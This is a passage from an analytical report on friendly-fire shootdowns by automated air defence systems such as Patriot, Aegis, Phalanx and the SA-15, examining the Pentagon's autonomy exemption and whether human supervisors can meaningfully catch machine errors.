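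The Army's air defence commander, Major General Michael Vane, asked a third group, from the Army Research Laboratory, to explain how such incidents had become almost inevitable. Hawley (2007) traces the cause back some 25 years in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, named after the Army's programme for matching equipment to its users. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without finding out whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers assumed that crews would compensate, but nobody tested that assumption, and the warnings were not included in operators' training.

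Hawley also quotes the Army's secret inquiry, which criticised "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews with so little training. The British board had described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. Both can be right, because the crew had completed the Army's course, which taught them to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. According to Hawley, the Army's culture was one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and the British board described the crews' training in nearly the same words.

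The largest factual disagreement is about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, while the British board gives about a minute. The board deserves more weight, since it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, and Hawley mentions the figure only in passing, while discussing ballistic missiles. The difference matters because in ten seconds a crew can do little more than accept or refuse a recommendation, but in a minute they could have looked at the track's history, asked the neighbouring battery to relay a question, or waited.

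The word "autonomous" also causes confusion. The British board used it to describe a battery cut off from its headquarters. After the war, an Army briefing urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against automatic mode, but the phrase probably referred to batteries without communications. The crew of such a battery can still approve every shot, as the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did.

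### Eighteen per cent of engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the main phase of the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets. The resulting fratricide rate of 18% prompted General Vane's request. This rate excludes the F-16, because no Patriot fired at it, and the false tracks on which crews held fire.

The shootdowns look much rarer when measured per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days, so Patriots shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The board compared the 41,000 sorties with the nine missile engagements and reported a ratio of roughly 4,000 to 1 (the quotient is about 4,560). A Patriot commander might care about the 18%, which measures how often a launch hits the wrong side, while a pilot would care more about the risk on each flight. Neither figure measures how often the software was wrong.

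The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles largely determines how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose that the software flags every real missile and also mislabels a small fraction *e* of friendly sorties. With *m* missiles and *f* friendly sorties, the share of alarms that are real is

*m* / (*m* + *ef*).

The error rates below are invented. The missiles and sorties are those of 2003.

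| Share of friendly sorties mislabelled | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 500 | 82 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8 | 9 | 52% |
| 1 in 50,000 | about 1 | 9 | 92% |

At an error rate of 1 in 500, the software is right about 99.8% of friendly flights, but nine out of ten of its alarms are still false. A crew who fired at every alarm would destroy 82 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles. If the enemy had launched 900 missiles instead, the same software would still have raised 82 false alarms, but 92% of its alarms would have been real, and trusting it would have been reasonable. The software would be identical in both wars, so testing it against missiles alone could not show how dangerous it would be over Iraq.

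The number of sorties understates the risk to friendly aircraft, because one aircraft can pass several batteries. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the crew, looking at speed and flight history, caught nine out of ten false alarms in the 1-in-500 example, about eight would remain. If two radars each mislabelled 1 flight in 500 for unrelated reasons, both would mislabel the same flight only once in 250,000. That is why the crews near Karbala found agreement between two batteries so persuasive. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software and reported to the same command centre, so one fault could cause the same error in both. The speed reading would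 have been a better check, because it did not depend on the label.

Crews evidently did catch many of these errors. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, compared with two fatal launches. Some of those tracks probably vanished on their own, and some did not come from aircraft, so the figures cannot be used to calculate a success rate for human judgment. The crews' record was still much better than the 18% suggests, even though the Army had trained them to trust the machine.

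### A substantial success at missile defence

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success", and the results against ballistic missiles support that judgment. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports a Central Command statement that units did not engage another six missiles because of where they were predicted to land. Army commanders credited one early intercept with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at a base in Kuwait.

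The board conceded that these missiles were fairly slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight, although their short range made them harder to deal with. Nine missiles in 30 days also fell short of the massed attack the Army had prepared for. The record shows that Patriot could hit such missiles, but it is weaker evidence that the system needed to run as automatically as it did, because crews seldom faced several missiles at once and nobody has published how long they had to respond to each of the nine.

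Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the board's report had confirmed the system performed as designed. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, thought operators could take a larger part in the decision without slowing it much. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives and hoped the incidents would not slow future operations.

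### The four conditions, applied in hindsight

The Pentagon wrote its defensive exemption in 2012, nine years after the shootdowns. Applying the exemption's four conditions to them shows which problems those conditions would have caught.

| Condition | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical or saturation attack | On the screen, yes; in fact there was no attack | No attack; label on the screen unknown | On the screen, yes; in fact there was no attack |
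| Operator supervision | Yes; the Patriot crew launched | Apparently not; the Patriot crew had taken cover | Yes, at the battery and the command centre |
| Materiel target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local defence | Yes; the battery was defending itself | Unknown | Yes; the battery was defending itself and a nearby unit |

Only the F-16 case clearly breaks a condition of the exemption, and only if the press account of the absent crew is right. The two fatal cases formally meet the conditions. A jet counts as materiel even with people inside it, and both batteries were protecting themselves or troops close by, though it is debatable whether a battery in the field is an "installation". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also did more than the exemption requires, because they chose to fire, so a rule requiring a person to approve every shot would have permitted that launch.

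The condition on time is the hardest to apply. The exemption covers weapons that intercept attempted attacks, and nobody was attacking, so a strict reading would exclude both shootdowns. But the crews could act only on what their screens showed, which was an attack a minute or less away. The exemption also depends on intended use. Patriot was in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, which arrive fast, so it would have qualified even on the day the Tornado was lost.

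None of the four conditions covers whether the system can tell a missile from a friendly aircraft, or how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. The directive leaves both to ordinary testing and to commanders' care. By 2003 testers had seen the misclassifications, and commanders deployed Patriot where there were 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

### What the Army changed

After the shootdowns, some units kept their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any launch. Hawley calls this a poor solution in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army later replaced it with a setting called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. In terms of the four conditions, Weapon Safe turns an operator-supervised weapon back into a semi-autonomous one for as long as the crew leave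 it on.

In Britain, the commander who reviewed the board's work recommended an IFF check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. In May 2004 the ministry reported that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted the Americans to repair Mode 4 and set up safe return corridors for aircraft. Better identification does not eliminate friendly fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18, even though, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, everyone involved had the newer Mode 5 and a shared data link.

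The Army also moved towards having a larger team decide on engagements. New software and a battalion-level fire coordination centre, modelled on the operations room of an Aegis cruiser, were meant to replace the judgment of two people in a van. When Hawley's team watched the trials in 2006, crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units nevertheless mostly omitted these problems.

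Training and staffing changed least. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with expert feedback, with good results. Units then got access to extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important reform. The Army also kept moving soldiers on before they could become expert, which takes several years. After a later trial, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

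The rules for choosing a mode also changed. By about 2020, according to Brookings, the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce fratricide. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose, and typically used automatic mode. The new rule would protect a jet that the computer recognised as an aircraft. But in 2003 the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, and the later manual would still have permitted an automatic launch against both.

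## Whether a person who can only stop the weapon controls it

The Pentagon's supervision condition requires that an operator be able to stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable. A sailor watching a Phalanx in automatic mode meets this condition by sitting within reach of the hold-fire control, whether or not they would notice a mistake in time.

Some researchers think the power to stop a process is the truest form of oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses Baum and Laux's distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. The first is part of the process, which produces nothing without them, while the second stands outside it and can correct what it produces. On this view, someone who approves every output out of habit provides no oversight. This reverses the usual ranking, in which approving each shot counts as the stronger control.

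But a person described as "on the loop" may not correct anything. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that the phrase usually means a human could intervene but need not. It also distinguishes being kept informed, as a friend might be, from being part of a control loop, in which a person's actions change what the machine does next.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor controls a weapon only if they can catch its mistakes. This requires five things, each with a formal version that an inspector could check and a practical version that matters in an attack.

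| What the supervisor needs | Formal version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| To see what the machine sees | The screen shows the track and its label | The screen also shows the speed, height, history and IFF result behind the label |
| To understand its rule | The operator has passed the course | The operator knows which harmless objects fit the rule and has practised on them |
| Time | There is a stop control | The operator can notice the error, decide and act, and the command can take effect, before the weapon hits |
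| Authority | The rules permit an override | The operator knows that they may stop a shot without asking anyone |
| Confidence that others will accept a veto | No rule punishes a veto | Earlier vetoes, including mistaken ones, did not damage anyone's career |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends, for automated decisions in general, training overseers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong and protecting their careers where managers judge them by throughput. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military uses of civilian research, adds that operators cannot meaningfully override a decision they cannot inspect, and that their command must still reach the weapon when the communications link is poor.

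People can easily overestimate how much time an operator has to stop a weapon. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and each step takes time. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second. If a sailor needs two seconds to see that the gun is firing at the wrong object and press the control, the gun has already fired 150 rounds, and the first has reached an object one kilometre away. A veto is useful only before the gun fires. A Patriot crew has longer because they can abort an interceptor in flight.

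The engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation has ten levels, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer on air defence. At the sixth level, the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. At the seventh, it acts and then informs the operator. The same automatic mode can be at level six against a slow target and, in effect, at level seven against one too fast for the operator to veto in time.

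Crews also learn which mistakes their superiors will forgive. An operator who stops a shot at a real missile may lose the ship, while one who lets the machine fire has followed procedure. The Army sent mixed signals after 2003. According to Hawley, its board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer who had failed to stop the engagement of the F/A-18. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

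### Long watches and fading skills

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated operators struggle to keep effective watch on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Vane described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Designers sometimes require operators to keep a log so that they stay attentive, but people can fill in a log without thinking about the entries.

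Operators who mostly watch are slower to notice a problem and slower to take over once they notice it. Over months they may also lose basic skills. Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice upset its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew, facing many confusing alerts, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The accident raised the concern that automation had left pilots too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. Hawley considers simulators only a partial remedy, because routine training does not always cover the extreme situations that need a skilled person.

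Operators may also defer to the display. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, when people miss something because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. A Patriot crew that fires at a mislabelled jet makes an error of commission.

### How often people follow a wrong machine

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes influential experiments. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six more. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

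Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They mostly did not check the aid, but overtrust in the ordinary sense does not explain the errors, since they put its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%.

Even so, the aid improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, because its benefit on the 88 events it got right outweighed its harm on the 12 it got wrong. If the students had kept responding at the same rates, the aid would have lowered their score once it was wrong on more than roughly one event in five. But they might have noticed so many errors and begun to check.

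A second experiment, with 144 students, tested remedies. Giving the pilot a partner made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling people that they must verify. Explaining automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce missed events. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were more like a busy second crew member than a dedicated checker.

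Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of those in one simulator study shut down an engine because of a false fire message, though they said afterwards that the message alone did not justify it.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 135 people play a drone operator. Each participant saw eight images, marked with enemy or civilian symbols, for about two-thirds of a second each. They had to recall which symbol had been on one of the images before deciding whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. The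 researchers chose a task that would leave people unsure of their memory, and did not intend it to model real targeting.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found much less deference among future officers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

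In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The trials counted include those in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

West Point's training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. They scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also took part in 2025, after AI tools had become familiar, while the civilians took part in 2022.

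The same researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and infer that training had not eliminated distrust. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials equals the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Across the whole survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge deferred to it most, and deference levelled off among the best informed. If the same is true of weapon crews, a short course on AI could make them more likely to defer to the weapon than no training would.

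### From the laboratory to the console

Trained crews should do better than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. When such studies did find the bias, it was much weaker. Several of the others used online workers, who are paid by the task and gain little from checking.

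In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of a robot's advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted the robot's moral authority, and none reported following its advice blindly. But a radar label is harder to doubt than a moral opinion, and people do not always know when they are deferring.

Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem:

- Kahn and Holbrook's participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. At a Patriot console the label comes first, so the operator may never form an independent view.
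- Participants had to answer every time. An operator supervising an automatic mode has to act in order to disagree, and doing nothing counts as consent.
- Skitka's students had an event to deal with about every 40 seconds. A real watch can pass for hours with nothing to do, and the system may be right every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.
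- Nobody was shooting at the participants. A crew who believe that a missile is coming at them have a strong reason to let the weapon fire.

Time pressure may make deferring to a machine more harmful without making it more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment on reading pathology samples in which time pressure did not make people follow wrong AI advice more often, but their performance suffered more when they followed it.

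None of these experiments measured how many wrong engagements a trained crew at an air defence console stops, and the supervision condition depends on that number.

### Hawley's verdict on Patriot

Hawley's evidence comes from crews. He began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about the human side of automation. He says he urged system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode, without success. After the 2003 shootdowns, he says, a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This account of his foresight is Hawley's own, but the 2005 version of the paper, written with Mares and Giammanco, does set out the literature on vigilance, lost skills and overtrust that he says he was drawing on.

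By his account, air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a rule requiring "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. The rule had little effect on design or operations. Officials would say a system met the requirement when the Army had put little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

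He sets three requirements for using such weapons prudently. Crews must accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it. They need expertise from practice on hard cases, not from rote drills. Developers must test the crew and machine together early enough to change the design, instead of leaving most of the evaluation until the end. He cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as organisations that stay wary through long uneventful periods, and says that Patriot units do not meet that standard.

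But Hawley also doubts that training is enough. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. If good training makes supervisors effective, the Pentagon can fix its condition by demanding better training. Otherwise, the condition gives false reassurance, and the safeguards have to be elsewhere.

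Patriot's record cannot show whether better training would work, because the Army never gave most crews the training that Hawley's team recommended. His doubts about training therefore rest on general research into monitoring, which is good evidence that people tire and lose skills but weaker evidence about what experts can do with a well-designed display.

The Air Force responded to the second shootdown in 2003 by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. These restrictions gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but he pointed out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval.

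### Similar machines in two services

If supervision depends on the people and their organisation, the same level of automation should produce different results for different operators and organisations. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of Patriot and Aegis partly tests this, because the two systems have nearly matching modes but the Army trusted Patriot more than the Navy trusted Aegis.

Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged Army crews to trust it. The researchers note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. The Navy manual with a warning to officers about faulty IFF equipment also described their training as "a never-ending process".

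A sceptical culture can fail too. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft descending and decided to fire.

The comparison suggests that culture matters, but it cannot separate the effect of culture from that of other differences. The sailors also had better means of control, since Aegis lets them write narrow rules for automatic fire, and a ship's operations room holds more people than a Patriot cabin. The two services have had only a handful of accidents, too few to show which approach kills fewer people by mistake.

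### Choosing rules before the attack

Defenders of automatic fire can reply that a supervisor does much more than stop shots. Sheridan lists five jobs: planning, teaching the computer by setting its goals and limits, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Hawley and colleagues describe this as a shift from handling single targets to managing the whole defence. Davidovic makes a similar point about Aegis, whose commander uses a mix of different kinds of control for different threats, so that the system carries out the commander's intent without the commander making every decision.

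Setting a weapon's limits in advance is real control, and often better than a veto. A well-chosen limit on speed or height protects every airliner that passes, which no sailor with two seconds to react can do. But the captain controls only the situations they foresaw, so if a friendly jet meets the criteria for attack, only someone watching at that moment can save it.

Another problem with the reply is that the Pentagon's condition concerns the operator who monitors the weapon, who may have had no part in choosing its settings. The directive covers commanders separately, through general duties to allow for human judgment and take appropriate care. If the case for supervision depends on choices made beforehand, the exemption should require a named officer to choose the area, mode and limits, and to review them when the traffic or the threat changes. Patriot would still be a problem, because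 its automatic mode gives that officer few settings to choose.

Some designs let operators change how work is divided between them and the computer during operations. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators performed better when they could hand tasks to the computer and take them back as conditions changed. Switching takes time, so it suits a lull between attacks better than the last seconds of an attack.

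### When a person makes the result worse

A person may do more harm than good when defending against the fastest attacks. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a mass of incoming ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who must approve each shot. He also warns against supervisors who are "too closely on-the-loop", meaning they distrust the system and keep interrupting it when the defence depends on speed.

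Whether a supervisor helps depends on three quantities: the share *w* of the weapon's engagements that are mistakes, the chance *c* that the supervisor stops a mistaken one, and the chance *b* that they block a correct one. If a mistaken shot costs *F* and an unopposed missile costs *M*, the supervisor does more good than harm when

*w* × *c* × *F* > (1 − *w*) × *b* × *M*.

The table uses an invented supervisor who catches half of all mistakes and wrongly blocks 2% of correct shots.

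| Share of engagements that are mistakes | Mistaken shots stopped, per 1,000 engagements | Real missiles let through, per 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 in 20 | 25 | 19 |
| 1 in 2 | 250 | 10 |

During a mass attack in an otherwise empty sky, nearly all of the weapon's engagements are correct, and this supervisor would let 40 missiles through for each friendly aircraft saved. Near a busy airport with no enemy in sight, the same supervisor would be an excellent safeguard. If letting a missile through is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the supervisor becomes worth having when about one engagement in 26 is a mistake.

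The argument therefore holds against requiring a person to approve every shot in a saturation attack, but it is much weaker against having a supervisor at all. Supervisors who watch without interfering do not hinder the defence, and they can still switch the weapon to manual when the attack ends, or after one bad shot and before the next. They can do this over minutes, even when no single engagement leaves time for a veto. There is no case for removing the person when the sky is uncrowded or the target is a lone aircraft.

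The Pentagon could measure *c* and *b* by mixing known false tracks with real threats in exercises and counting what crews stop. The directive requires the services to certify that operators are properly trained, but it sets no minimum for either figure. The rate at which operators agree with the machine would not be an adequate substitute, because a high rate may come partly from the design. Davidovic points out that developers adjust displays and training until operators accept the recommendations that testers consider correct.

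## Materiel targets: when the object has people aboard

The third condition of the US exemption is that the weapon selects materiel targets, meaning military equipment and not people. One reason for this condition is that correctly shooting down an incoming missile kills nobody, so no machine has selected a person to kill. Another is that a computer can recognise a missile much more easily than an enemy soldier in a crowd.

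Both reasons apply well to an uncrewed missile but much less well to a fighter jet. A military aircraft counts as equipment even with two people inside, and enemy forces may lawfully attack it, so an automatic weapon can satisfy the condition and still kill a crew every time it hits a valid target. Both versions of the Pentagon's directive allow such targets, as does Senator Gillibrand's bill.

An airliner is a civilian object, so no reading of the condition allows a weapon to target one. But the condition limits only what the weapon is meant to select, so a weapon can meet it and still hit an airliner. On a radar screen, missiles, fighters and airliners all appear as tracks with a height, speed and course. A crew who mistake an airliner for a missile believe they are firing at materiel, and their weapon stays exempt after the shot because the exemption depends on intended use.

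The Pentagon could tighten the condition by allowing automatic fire only at uncrewed objects and requiring operators to approve every shot at a crewed aircraft. Like the Army's later rule for Patriot, this change would not help when the computer mislabelled the aircraft.

### Iran Air Flight 655

USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai. The shootdown killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

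Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which appears with his superiors' comments in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's computers had recorded the radar data, so his team could compare what Aegis showed with what the crew remembered.

*Vincennes* was already in a gunfight with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The ship and a frigate had opened fire four minutes earlier. The airliner left 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's military also used, and the first missile hit it seven minutes after take-off.

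The crew initially labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator then reported an IFF reply in a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner sent only a civilian code throughout. The operator's equipment did not follow a moving track automatically. For almost 90 seconds it stayed set on the area around the airport, where a parked military aircraft may well have sent the reply. An officer had a sailor check the airline timetable, but the sailor did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the sailor's failure to find it partly to the darkness of the operations room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

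When the aircraft was less than 28 kilometres away, a sailor began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. Aegis recorded it climbing the whole time, and it was at about 4,100 metres when the first missile struck. Fogarty thought the sailor might have confused range figures with altitude figures. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the sailor to fit the data to an attack the crew already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking his console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

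The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. His air defence adviser wanted to engage at 20 nautical miles, but Rogers waited until the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away. When one officer jumped up and told him it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. On another American ship, USS *Sides*, a crew member identified the track as a pilgrim flight. A colleague recalled reporting this to the duty officer, who did not remember hearing it.

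Rogers gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button that authorised the launch. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. The Pentagon left the section on Aegis's preset rules blank in the released text, so outsiders cannot tell which rules were active.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his computer system. That makes Flight 655 the best-documented case of a crew making an error that its automated system did not. An Aegis rule written for sea-skimming missiles would have ignored an object at this height, flying at just under 200 metres a second, but a looser rule that also covered diving fighters might have engaged it.

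The computer's advantage was limited, though. Admiral William Crowe, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. *Vincennes*'s radar operators could not even tell how large it was. The ship's big shared screens could not show altitude in real time either, so officers had to read it as a number on a small display. This design made the data easy to miss, and the crew misread it even though it was correct. Crowe and Fogarty both wanted the display changed.

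Fear of another *Stark* also affected Rogers's decision. The crew of that frigate never fired during the Iraqi attack in 1987, and the Navy then told captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot. Fogarty listed the attack among the main reasons for the decision. When a navy trains its crews or sets its software to avoid one kind of mistake, it makes the opposite mistake more likely.

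Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and called the aircraft's failure to answer warnings negligent. Fogarty's findings weaken this criticism. The airliner was climbing normally inside its assigned air corridor. Its pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and the ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Fogarty recommended no punishment. The head of Central Command sent the air defence adviser a letter of censure, which the defence secretary ordered withdrawn.

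### Two accidents with Phalanx

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* was bombarding Iraqi positions when the crew of a British destroyer saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, *Missouri* launched chaff, which drifted down between it and the frigate USS *Jarrett*. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, which the crew had set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its shells hit *Missouri* without killing anyone.

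This is the clearest case of a machine choosing the wrong object by itself, although sailors had created the conditions by raising a false alarm, launching chaff and leaving the gun in automatic mode. It also shows that chaff can be dangerous near another ship's gun. Firing at the chaff did not violate the materiel condition, since chaff is equipment and the people endangered were on a ship that the gun had not targeted. It is unclear why slowly drifting chaff passed the gun's speed test.

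In the Japanese case, investigators blamed a person. On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* used its Phalanx to shoot down an American A-6E that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. Both aviators ejected, and *Yūgiri* rescued them. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, has the aircraft flying at about 200 metres and 340 knots, with the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. The target was therefore a little over half a minute behind the aircraft, so if the order to fire came early, only the aircraft would be within range.

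A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Japan's naval chief later ruled this out and blamed human error (Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*). In October the investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had confirmed the aircraft's position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996). None of these accounts gives the gun's mode. If it was in automatic mode, the order allowed the gun to select its own target, and it selected the aircraft, which was nearer and much larger than the intended target. If it was in manual mode, the officer would have approved a particular target without checking what it was.

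### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian forces were expecting an American attack. The weapon was a Russian-made SA-15, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

Iran's civil aviation authority traced the error to the radar's alignment. Soldiers had moved the vehicle about 100 metres before dawn and had not realigned it. The airliner was flying on a heading of 309 degrees, roughly north-west, but the battery's equipment showed 56 degrees, according to World of Aviation. The 107-degree difference was enough to make an aircraft leaving the city's airport appear to be approaching from the south-west. A misaligned radar adds the same error to every direction it measures, so any other aircraft on the screen would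 have been displaced by the same angle, which an alert crew or commander might have noticed.

The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing* summarises the Iranian findings that the crew could not reach their command centre and fired twice without approval. Under Iranian rules, both the operator and senior officers were supposed to approve the shot. The rule failed because the battery was cut off from its command, as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had been. The military had cleared the airliner for departure a few minutes earlier, but the battery's crew evidently did not know that.

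Outsiders have not been able to test this account. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls the misalignment plausible but notes that Iran supplied no evidence for it. A Canadian government forensic team was more sceptical, and its *Command and Control Failures* faults Iran for not explaining why commanders missed the misalignment and did not order the operator to stand down. Missile experts told the team that, even after launch, the operator could probably have made the missile miss by switching off its radar guidance (*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*). The operator therefore probably had the power to intervene that the Pentagon's supervision condition calls for, but had no reason to use it while still believing the target was hostile.

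### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for missiles. The two crew members of one jet ejected before an interceptor hit it. The pilot of the other jet switched on the afterburners, and the second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

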